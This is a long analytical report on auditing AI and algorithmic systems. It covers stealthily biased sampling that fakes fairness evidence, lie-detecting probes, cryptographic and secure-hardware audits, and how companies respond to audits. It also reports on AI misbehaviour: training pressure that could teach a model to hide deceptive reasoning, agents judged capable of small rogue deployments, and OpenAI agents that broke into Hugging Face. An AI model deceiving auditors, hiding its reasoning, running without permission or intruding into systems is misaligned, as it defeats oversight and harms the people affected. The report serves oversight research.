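In the survey, 28 of 43 auditors said they needed clients to commit to fixing problems within a set time but did not get this, a more common complaint than being unable to publish. Also, 80% of auditors had recommended at least one change that the client did not make. This figure includes auditors whose clients made nearly all the changes they recommended, so it is not the share of recommendations that clients ignored.

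## Experiments on whether disclosed evidence can be trusted

One of the New York auditors said it would be easy to pick rows of data that make a hiring tool look good. A company can go further and pick rows that also look like a fair cross-section of everyone it assessed, so readers of the published data would have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

### A sample that looks both fair and representative

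Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, describe a lender that publishes some of its decisions as evidence of fairness. In their example, converted here to dollars, applicants' incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000 for both men and women. The lender approves men who earn more than $30,000 but only women who earn more than $50,000. It has decided on about 500 men and 500 women and publishes 200 of these decisions.

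| | Men approved | Men rejected | Women approved | Women rejected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 350 | 150 | 250 | 250 | 0.71 |
| Honest sample of 200 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Published sample of 200 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 1.00 |

The lender first sets quotas of 60 approvals and 40 rejections for each sex. If it filled these quotas at random, the sample would contain too many poor men and too many rich women. The men's average income would be about $45,000 and the women's about $55,000, when both should be $50,000. Someone familiar with local incomes might notice.

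Compared with an honest sample, the lender needs ten more rejected men and ten fewer approved men, so it adds men who earn just under $30,000 and leaves out men who earn slightly more. For women, it adds those who earn slightly more than $50,000 and leaves out those who earn just under it. This makes each group's average income wrong by only about $600, and every record in the sample is genuine.

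Real applicants differ in many ways besides income, so Fukuchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm that handles many characteristics at once. It searches for the sample closest to the full dataset among those that meet the quotas. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest total change to people's characteristics needed to turn one set of records into the other.

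In the lending example, a checker had the incomes and sexes of 200 other applicants and used a standard statistical test to compare them with the lender's sample. Over 100 repetitions, the test flagged about 5% of the doctored samples, the same rate at which it would flag honest ones. A histogram might have worked better here, because it would show hardly any men earning between $30,000 and $40,000. That gap depends on the lender's sharp cut-off, though, and Fukuchi and colleagues found that a lender whose decisions are partly random can be harder to catch.

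The method also worked on real records from COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Fukuchi and colleagues selected 2,000 of 4,000 records so that Black and white defendants were about equally likely to have a medium or high score. The selected records looked as representative as a random sample when measured by Wasserstein distance.

In these tests, the checker's own data included no decisions, so the simplest disclosure that would expose the lender is how many men and women it approved and rejected among all 1,000 applicants. Those totals give a ratio of 0.71. The lender could lie about them, but a regulator could compare them with the lender's books. Having the auditor draw the sample would be safer still, and the EU's rules for large platforms already forbid the platform from interfering with that choice.

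In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied a better-informed checker, which held the company's full dataset, including the decisions, and applied seven tests. The company knew the tests and could try 100 samples for each version of the trick. Large gaps were then hard to hide. On one US census dataset with a true impact ratio of 0.32, the best undetected sample reached only 0.35 when the company submitted a tenth of its data, and no improvement escaped detection when it submitted a fifth.

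Smaller gaps were easier to hide. On another dataset, a true ratio of 0.67 could become 0.95 with a tenth of the data, or 0.84 with a fifth, and both would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But on a bank fraud dataset where only about 1% of cases had the outcome, even a ratio of 0.35 could become 1.00, because this took changes to only a few records. Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and several different tests. But a regulator that holds the full dataset can calculate the true ratio itself, so it needs these tests mainly to find out whether the company tried to deceive the auditor.

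*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) proves that if a platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling when an auditor queries the model directly to estimate a gap between groups. Modern models are often very flexible, so the number of queries matters more than how auditors choose them.

### How much access, data and computing power help

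Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from three resources at once: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries) and computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network called a probe, trained on cases where they knew the right answer. A larger probe represents an auditor with more computing power.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answers, and the next level adds a measure of the model's confidence. Higher levels add the hidden layers (the intermediate steps of the model's calculation), starting with the one closest to the answer. Goyal and colleagues tried combinations of the three resources on three tasks and ran each combination 64 times.

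| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

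The fairness gap in the first task is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues produced a wide range of gaps by rewarding some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, so an auditor who sees enough of them has little need to examine its internals.

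In the second task, a dishonest developer replaces the model's real response to a query with its response to a similar query. The developer picks one on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer, so the false response looks plausible. The score for this task is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

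Probes given only the answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the confidence measure added 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the answer added 0.06, and the one closest to the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so full access made manipulation detectable but far from obvious. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

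For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which a language model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. Adding the first hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit without giving access to the whole model.

The lie detection results also show that more data can partly replace access to hidden layers. Probes with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while probes with 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92. A developer that refuses to reveal any hidden layers could therefore allow an audit of nearly the same quality by disclosing thirty times as much data. For the Mistral model, more data could make up for the missing layers completely. Probes with both one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations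 still did best, scoring 0.98.

Access and data cannot replace each other in every audit. When the probe used only the answers, no amount of data helped to detect manipulated ones. For the fairness gap, access was a poor substitute for data: an auditor with only 4 or 10 queries gained just 0.01 to 0.02 from seeing the internals. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify all the resources for each type of audit, not just the level of access. This seems right, and it gives the two sides more terms to negotiate.

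High scores also depended on the kind of lie. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but only 0.67 on others. On one kind, in which the model changes its usual answer because a question seems dangerous, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data sometimes made the results on new lies worse. Auditors who report a lie detector's accuracy should therefore specify which lies they tested.

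These results may not hold in real audits. The classifiers were tiny and took only five inputs, and a real auditor would rarely have more than a thousand similar models with known answers to train on. The charts that compare combinations show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. But better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources.

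Goyal and colleagues did not vary documentation, so their results can't show whether a good datasheet would replace some access or data. They suggest that others could add documentation and system logs to the framework. The auditors who complained in interviews about poor documentation would probably expect a good datasheet to help a lot.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a company prove it calculated an audit result correctly without revealing the private data behind the calculation. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) used this method in an audit procedure called ZkAudit, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*.

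The developer first publishes a "commitment" to its training data and model weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then proves that it produced those weights by training on that data. An outsider can then propose a calculation, such as a check for training images that closely resemble a photographer's work. The developer runs it privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that the answer was computed from the committed data and weights.

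Anyone can check one of these proofs in about a hundredth of a second, but producing one is slow. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds for an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters. A copyright audit of a classifier trained on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive example cost $8,456, because the developer had to train a film recommender twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations.

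Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare that cost with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large US company. The comparison favors ZkAudit, since a financial audit covers a whole company and their audit covers one question about a small recommender.

Training remains much harder to prove than a single run of a model because it involves far more computation and often some randomness, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes. Most later progress has come from limiting what is proved. *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness score for a finished model, and took 343 seconds for one with 47 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster method that reveals selected parts of the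 calculation, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest model in this group, with 13 billion parameters. Its method proves how well a committed model does on text that the auditor supplies, but doesn't prove how the model was trained. The paper estimates that producing a proof for one passage of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) would take 131 seconds, and checking it would take less than half a second. The developer would also need roughly half an hour to commit to the weights, but only once per model.

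These figures are sums of timings for separate parts of the calculation, so a complete audit could take longer. Even at the estimated speed, a test with 1,000 passages of that length would take about 36 hours on one processor. That might be acceptable for an annual audit of a small model, but the most capable models are much larger.

In this procedure, the auditor chooses the test only after the developer has committed to the model, because a developer that knows the test in advance can prepare for it, as with leaked benchmark questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a test its developer knew in advance, with a valid proof, and still do badly on new data. The paper recommends drawing fresh test data after the developer has committed to its model. An audit report that includes a proof should therefore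 state when the developer first saw the test.

### Audits inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor also signs a statement that identifies the software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to audit a model when neither side wants to show its material to the other.

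The developer sends the encrypted model to the sealed area, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The processor runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with digital fingerprints of the model and test it used. Later, a customer can ask for a signed statement that the model answering their questions is the one that received the score. Few ordinary audit reports offer anything similar. The method also keeps the test questions secret from the developer.

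Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they had to compress to fit. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for such models. Their figures imply that the sealed version cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU and ran about 110 times more slowly. The lower figure of 21.7 they quote is for an ordinary processor without the sealed area.

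Most of the overhead arose because their secure hardware had no GPU. Newer GPUs have a secure mode, and Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a polished version running on them could bring the overhead down to about five times. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described this mode as limited to a single GPU, which would rule out the largest models. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that protect several connected GPUs and let an outsider verify the whole setup. Secure hardware is therefore much closer than cryptographic proofs to being practical for large models.

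The main disadvantage of secure hardware is that everyone has to trust its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such systems. Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false result less likely, but as Schnabl and colleagues note, a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends cryptographic proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to rely on a hardware manufacturer, and secure hardware when the parties are willing to trust one.

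### What a valid proof does not establish

Neither method can show that the auditor chose the right test. A developer could prove that its model scored 95% on an irrelevant test. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates cover one specific property and do not guarantee that a model is safe or suitable for a particular use.

The methods do not show that the data is genuine or complete either. The lender in the earlier example could commit to its 200 carefully chosen records and produce a valid proof that the impact ratio is 1.00. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. A proof also can't supply information missing from genuine data. For the invented hiring tool, a company could prove that the ratio is 0.80 for the 1,800 applicants whose sex it recorded, but readers would learn nothing about the other 200.

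A company could also run several audits and publish only the proof it likes, so the audit registry that Raji, Xu and colleagues proposed would still be useful.

Proofs are most useful when readers already accept the test and the data but doubt the company's arithmetic or suspect that it switched models. To settle other doubts, readers still need a written account of where the data came from, who selected it and why the auditor chose that test. A company can usually publish this account without revealing any records or model weights.

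## Whether systems change after an audit, and how anyone can tell

An audit report describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. Readers may also want to know whether the company later fixed the faults, since most auditors in the 2021 survey had seen a client fail to carry out at least one recommendation. This is hard to find out because the company usually controls both the system and the public account of any changes to it.

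### Face analysis software after a public audit

The best-known before-and-after study concerns software from 2017 and 2018 that classified photographed faces as male or female. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on photographs of members of parliament. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 without identifying anyone, and the companies' names became public in February 2018.

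Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its software to police, and Kairos, which had responded publicly to the first audit. None of the companies had to cooperate, because the researchers used the products as any outside developer could.

In this table, the gap is the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups on which the product did worst and best. The groups were darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women.

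| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

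All three companies named in the audit released new versions of their systems, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the companies to act, and suggest that naming several rivals at once put competitive pressure on each.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker support for this than it looks, because nobody had tested those two companies' systems in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 49 points then, it would have narrowed by as much as IBM's. The companies may also have differed in other ways, since the ones named were not chosen at random. Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

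Even if the audit caused the improvements, publicity may not have been the main reason. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results and only about two weeks after the press named the company, so it had probably started work before the coverage. The private warning may have been enough, or IBM may have acted because it knew the results would be published.

IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini's retest measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers accepted whichever answer the software rated more likely. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have expected far fewer mistakes than the software made in ordinary use.

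The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, which made it harder to tune a product to the test. But they had published enough detail for a company to assemble the same set, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces as a result. They also ignored any face that a product failed to detect, so a new version that stopped detecting difficult faces would have seemed more accurate.

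The companies published little about what they had changed. Their statements suggest that they used more varied training data, but outsiders could not tell which data or whether the training method had also changed. The missing detail matters because a repair can cause new problems. To address the faults the audit found, IBM built one dataset from photographs collected from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

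Improvement on one task is also weak evidence of improvement on others. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Among those that check whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

### Tracing responses to evaluations of frontier models

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies responded to outside evaluators' findings, rather than retesting any models. Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote *Audit Cards*, wrote it with three others.

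The researchers' sample has 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of them as unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own public safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

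The researchers found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding.

The study measures how often outsiders can trace a change to a finding, which is less often than companies make changes, so it doesn't show that companies left 86% of these problems unrepaired. A company might fix a fault quietly to avoid drawing attackers' attention to it, or fix it in the next model without crediting the evaluator. It might also have made a specific change that the researchers considered too small.

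The 25 documented responses are not all proven repairs, because a company could meet the definition by describing a new safeguard and crediting the evaluator, even if nobody tested whether the safeguard worked.

The researchers also documented some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one of these involved binding action. They compare evaluators of frontier models with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures like those bodies use for responding to findings, checking fixes and following up. This seems sensible because most frontier model evaluators cannot require companies to reply, and some academic findings may never have reached anyone at the company who could act on them.

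### Recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed public response to outside reviewers in August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. Anyone can download and modify them, so OpenAI cannot withdraw them or add safeguards later. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to test whether a malicious user could make it much more dangerous in biology or hacking. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method.

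OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent. An appendix describes the changes and explains why OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations. OpenAI gives no public reasons for not acting on the remaining eight.

Acting on all 22 recommendations would have been difficult because the reviewers disagreed. One recommendation was to drop a test about laboratory protocols from OpenAI's criteria because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. METR wanted additional checks on the same test and a justification for using it. OpenAI kept the test and explained that removing it would have left a major gap. Readers can judge that decision on its merits, which they could not do if OpenAI had published only the number of recommendations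 it adopted.

METR (2025) later published its own account of its 17 recommendations, which readers can compare with OpenAI's. METR counts eight as implemented, while it understood OpenAI to have counted nine. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High". OpenAI lists this among the changes it made, saying it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR considers the request only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published the criteria. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

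Another, smaller disagreement concerns METR's request for charts showing how scores in biology and hacking improve when the model gets more computing effort. OpenAI says it added them for both, but METR found them for only one test and still counted the request as implemented. Anyone can settle this by checking OpenAI's research paper. Readers can check many of METR's other requests the same way, because those also led to changes in the published text.

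METR originally described differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions, but a reader who wants to know what the review changed would find the early draft very useful.

These changes improved how OpenAI tested the model, but they were not meant to make the model safer. OpenAI had limited the review to testing methods and to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not adopt METR's one suggestion about reducing risk, which METR had rated as low priority.

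In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that outside reviewers found in one of its internal safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### What large platforms tell their auditors

Large platforms in the EU are legally required to respond to their auditors' recommendations, so their replies cover far more than those of frontier developers. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to the second annual audit of five services, including YouTube and Google Search. The auditor, EY, examined 352 obligations and reached a negative conclusion on 21. Google says it has already remedied 18 of those.

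Of these 18, Google fixed 11 during the audit, and EY assessed those fixes. For the other seven, readers have only Google's description of what it did. Nine of the 11 relate to faults from the first audit, so the second audit checked on earlier problems.

A dated retest can show whether a fault was fixed, as it did for Google Maps. One set of terms was available in only three of the EU's 24 official languages until 27 April 2025. From the next day it was available in all 24, and EY tested the new version and found that it complied for the rest of the audit period. EY still gave Google Maps a negative conclusion on this obligation, partly because another of its policies was missing in two languages.

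EY found that YouTube had failed to deal promptly with three of the ten reports it tested from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority. YouTube told EY that it had improved the process in March 2025, more than two months before the audit period ended, but EY did not test the new process. Google entered "N/A" in the part of the official template where the company is meant to explain why its measure is effective.

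On Google's three other audited platforms, one of four such reports had been late. Google repaired the technical cause in July 2025. It also promised to review the wider process, as EY had recommended, and to make further changes "to the extent necessary and appropriate". Google can reach its total of seven implemented recommendations only by counting these three platforms as finished, although it had not yet carried out the promised review.

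Google used similar wording to postpone other decisions. EY found that 23 YouTube policies were missing in two official languages and recommended publishing the translations. Google replied that it would assess the policies first. It was also still considering whether to give desktop users without a YouTube channel the same reporting button as everyone else, since they could already use an online form. Neither reply is an outright refusal, so neither would appear in a count of rejected recommendations.

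Google's summary also leaves out some unfinished recommendations. EY was satisfied overall with another 26 obligations but commented on them, and 20 of these still had at least one recommendation outstanding at the time of the report. One recommendation, which applied to all five services, was to keep better track of measures against systemic risks, including planned and actual dates, problems encountered and measures that Google had dropped. This information would make up much of a change record. Google said it would "evaluate potential improvements".

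Other platforms' replies vary just as much. Meta (2024) said it had already dealt with two of the five adverse findings in the first audit of Facebook and Instagram and was working on the other three. One of the two repairs let Facebook Dating users opt out of recommendations based on their activity, a change any user could check. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2024) describes how the company repaired a contact page for EU authorities, and gives the month of the repair and links to the page in several languages.

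X was much less cooperative on systemic risks. According to the DSA Observatory, X declined to implement recommendations from its first auditor, FTI, on assessing and reducing these risks. It argued that the European Commission was already investigating its compliance with the same duties, that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. The next audit did not resolve the dispute, because X's new auditor, BDO, gave no conclusion on duties under investigation.

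BDO was following guidance from an industry group of audit firms. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence that auditors have not seen. For the same reason, auditors in the first round reached no conclusion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their systemic risk duties. This caution makes some sense when judging compliance, but auditors could still check for changes. For example, X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it. A new auditor could report whether that document exists without deciding whether X broke the law.

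A platform may implement every audit recommendation and still work much as it did before. The DSA Observatory found that first-round recommendations on systemic risk were generally vague and procedural, and often involved clarifying policies or adding documentation. In the second round, EY's only recommendation to Google under the rule on recommender system transparency was that Google Maps should explicitly list "recency" among the factors it uses. This would improve the description of the system without changing how it works.

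### Changes announced, documented and retested

A company announces a change when it says it has fixed a fault. It documents the change when it also records what it altered, when, in which version and in response to which finding, as in the change record for the invented hiring tool. Someone retests the change by checking the new version for the original fault and reporting the result.

These steps do not always come in that order. Raji and Buolamwini retested face analysis products whose makers had documented little about their repairs, while YouTube documented a new process that its auditor had not tested. A customer mainly needs the retest, because it shows whether the product now works. A rival developer with the same fault needs the documentation, because it can't learn how to fix the fault from a better score.

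A retest of a safeguard is more informative if it covers the model both with and without it. Otherwise, a good result could mean either that the safeguard works or that the model never had the dangerous ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading developers rarely evaluated both versions. It recommends requiring developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, which would avoid publishing what a model can do without its safeguards.

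A retest can also be too small to show whether anything changed. Suppose Google's three smaller platforms changed nothing and still handled a quarter of trusted flaggers' reports late. If the next auditor tested four reports, as EY did, there would be about a 32% chance that all four were on time. With 20 reports, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. An auditor who can find only four reports should state the sample size beside the conclusion.

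A product can also be retested only while it is available. IBM shut down its face analysis service in 2020, so outsiders can no longer run the 2018 test on it and have to rely on the published figures.

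## Case reports on who decides what an audit publishes

OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison of two drafts from its review of the gpt-oss tests. METR agreed, and readers know this only because METR mentioned the request. Private contracts usually determine what an audit can publish, but in a few cases auditors and evaluators have published enough about their terms to show who could read which material and who could change the text.

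### HireVue and Pymetrics

HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates from recorded interviews, hired Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA to audit it. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release quoting the audit's favourable conclusion about fairness and bias. Anyone who wanted to read the report itself had to accept a non-disclosure agreement, so most people saw only what HireVue had chosen to quote.

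Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution who had seen the report, objected that it covered one narrow use of the software and did not support a claim about all of HireVue's assessments. The report also left out the analysis of candidates' faces, which had drawn much of the criticism of the company. A limited scope is normal in an audit, but the public knew the conclusion and not the scope, so HireVue could control what people learned from the audit without altering the report.

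Pymetrics let its auditors publish far more. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the source code and data of one candidate-screening product. They found, among other things, that the software correctly applied the four-fifths test that Pymetrics said it used. In 2021 they published their method, results and terms, and disclosed that Pymetrics had paid for the audit.

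Pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, which arguably gave the company more influence than a right to black out passages would have, because co-authors can also affect the emphasis. The paper was still much more useful to outsiders than HireVue's press release. Readers could see that the auditors had tested the tool against the four-fifths rule but not whether it picked good employees, and could argue that the auditors had chosen the wrong test.

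### Anthropic's pilot risk report

METR, the non-profit behind most of the published cases on frontier models, at first rejected the title of auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that were all covered by non-disclosure agreements and provided no meaningful oversight. METR still depends on developers' cooperation for most of its work. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports, 12 of which came from partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission.

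METR's October 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* was more ambitious. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. They describe the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic gave METR the complete report, the version with its planned redactions, an internal review and other unpublished evidence. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any of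 them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts were small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered details such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. It considered only two cuts important to its assessment. One was an estimate of the increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used to train Opus 4. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the estimate and added some details about the two models.

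STREAM recommends a similar arrangement, in which a third party vouches for specific missing details. But METR could not directly verify the computing power estimate, so a reader who trusted METR still had to trust Anthropic for that number.

The review also led Anthropic to correct its report. METR had sent a checklist of assumptions about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. Such penalties could teach it to hide those thoughts. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

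METR published the checklist but was not allowed to publish the company's answers. To test those answers, it got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good and other evaluators could copy it.

A mutual non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would look only for confidential information and would not try to approve the conclusions. That worked in this case, but a company facing a damaging conclusion might dispute what was informally agreed.

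METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, while the published version lists nine minor issues and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, so the public got a better report but cannot see most of what was wrong with the draft.

The changes to a later review are better documented. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Each has an appendix on how the two versions differ.

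### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exits

The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

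METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could use in the public report, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

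A company could leave the project for any reason until it had approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. This makes the list of participants hard to interpret. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading their private reports, the public report would still have named four. METR could have published the number of companies that started, but there are so few frontier developers that this might have identified those that left.

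There is a reasonable case for letting companies leave a pilot quietly. No company had been through this process before, and some might have refused to start if leaving meant bad publicity. Participants also gave METR information that it probably could not have obtained otherwise. But the option gives each company leverage throughout the project, even if the company never mentions it, because METR knows it would lose months of work if the company left.

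METR says these relationships affected what it published. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says it stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards next time. Given this caution, if the report doesn't criticize a particular company, that is only weak evidence that METR had no criticism of it.

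### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face started with a narrower agreement. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe three two-day visits to OpenAI. Only the first was originally planned. OpenAI invited them back once so it could answer questions about how it had assembled the data, and again because they had noted in their second report that the data was incomplete.

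By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files posted by the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which they needed for this analysis.

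OpenAI chose both the scope of the investigation and the data. The investigators could cover 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs.

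The last exclusion matters most for anyone who wants to know whether the problem could happen again, because an investigator who cannot examine the planned repairs cannot say whether they address the causes. OpenAI also published its own account of the incident on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the shared date does not mean that one document confirms the other.

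The contract guaranteed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators marked more of the cuts in the report than those terms required. The private version had quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets and noted where OpenAI had removed quantitative details.

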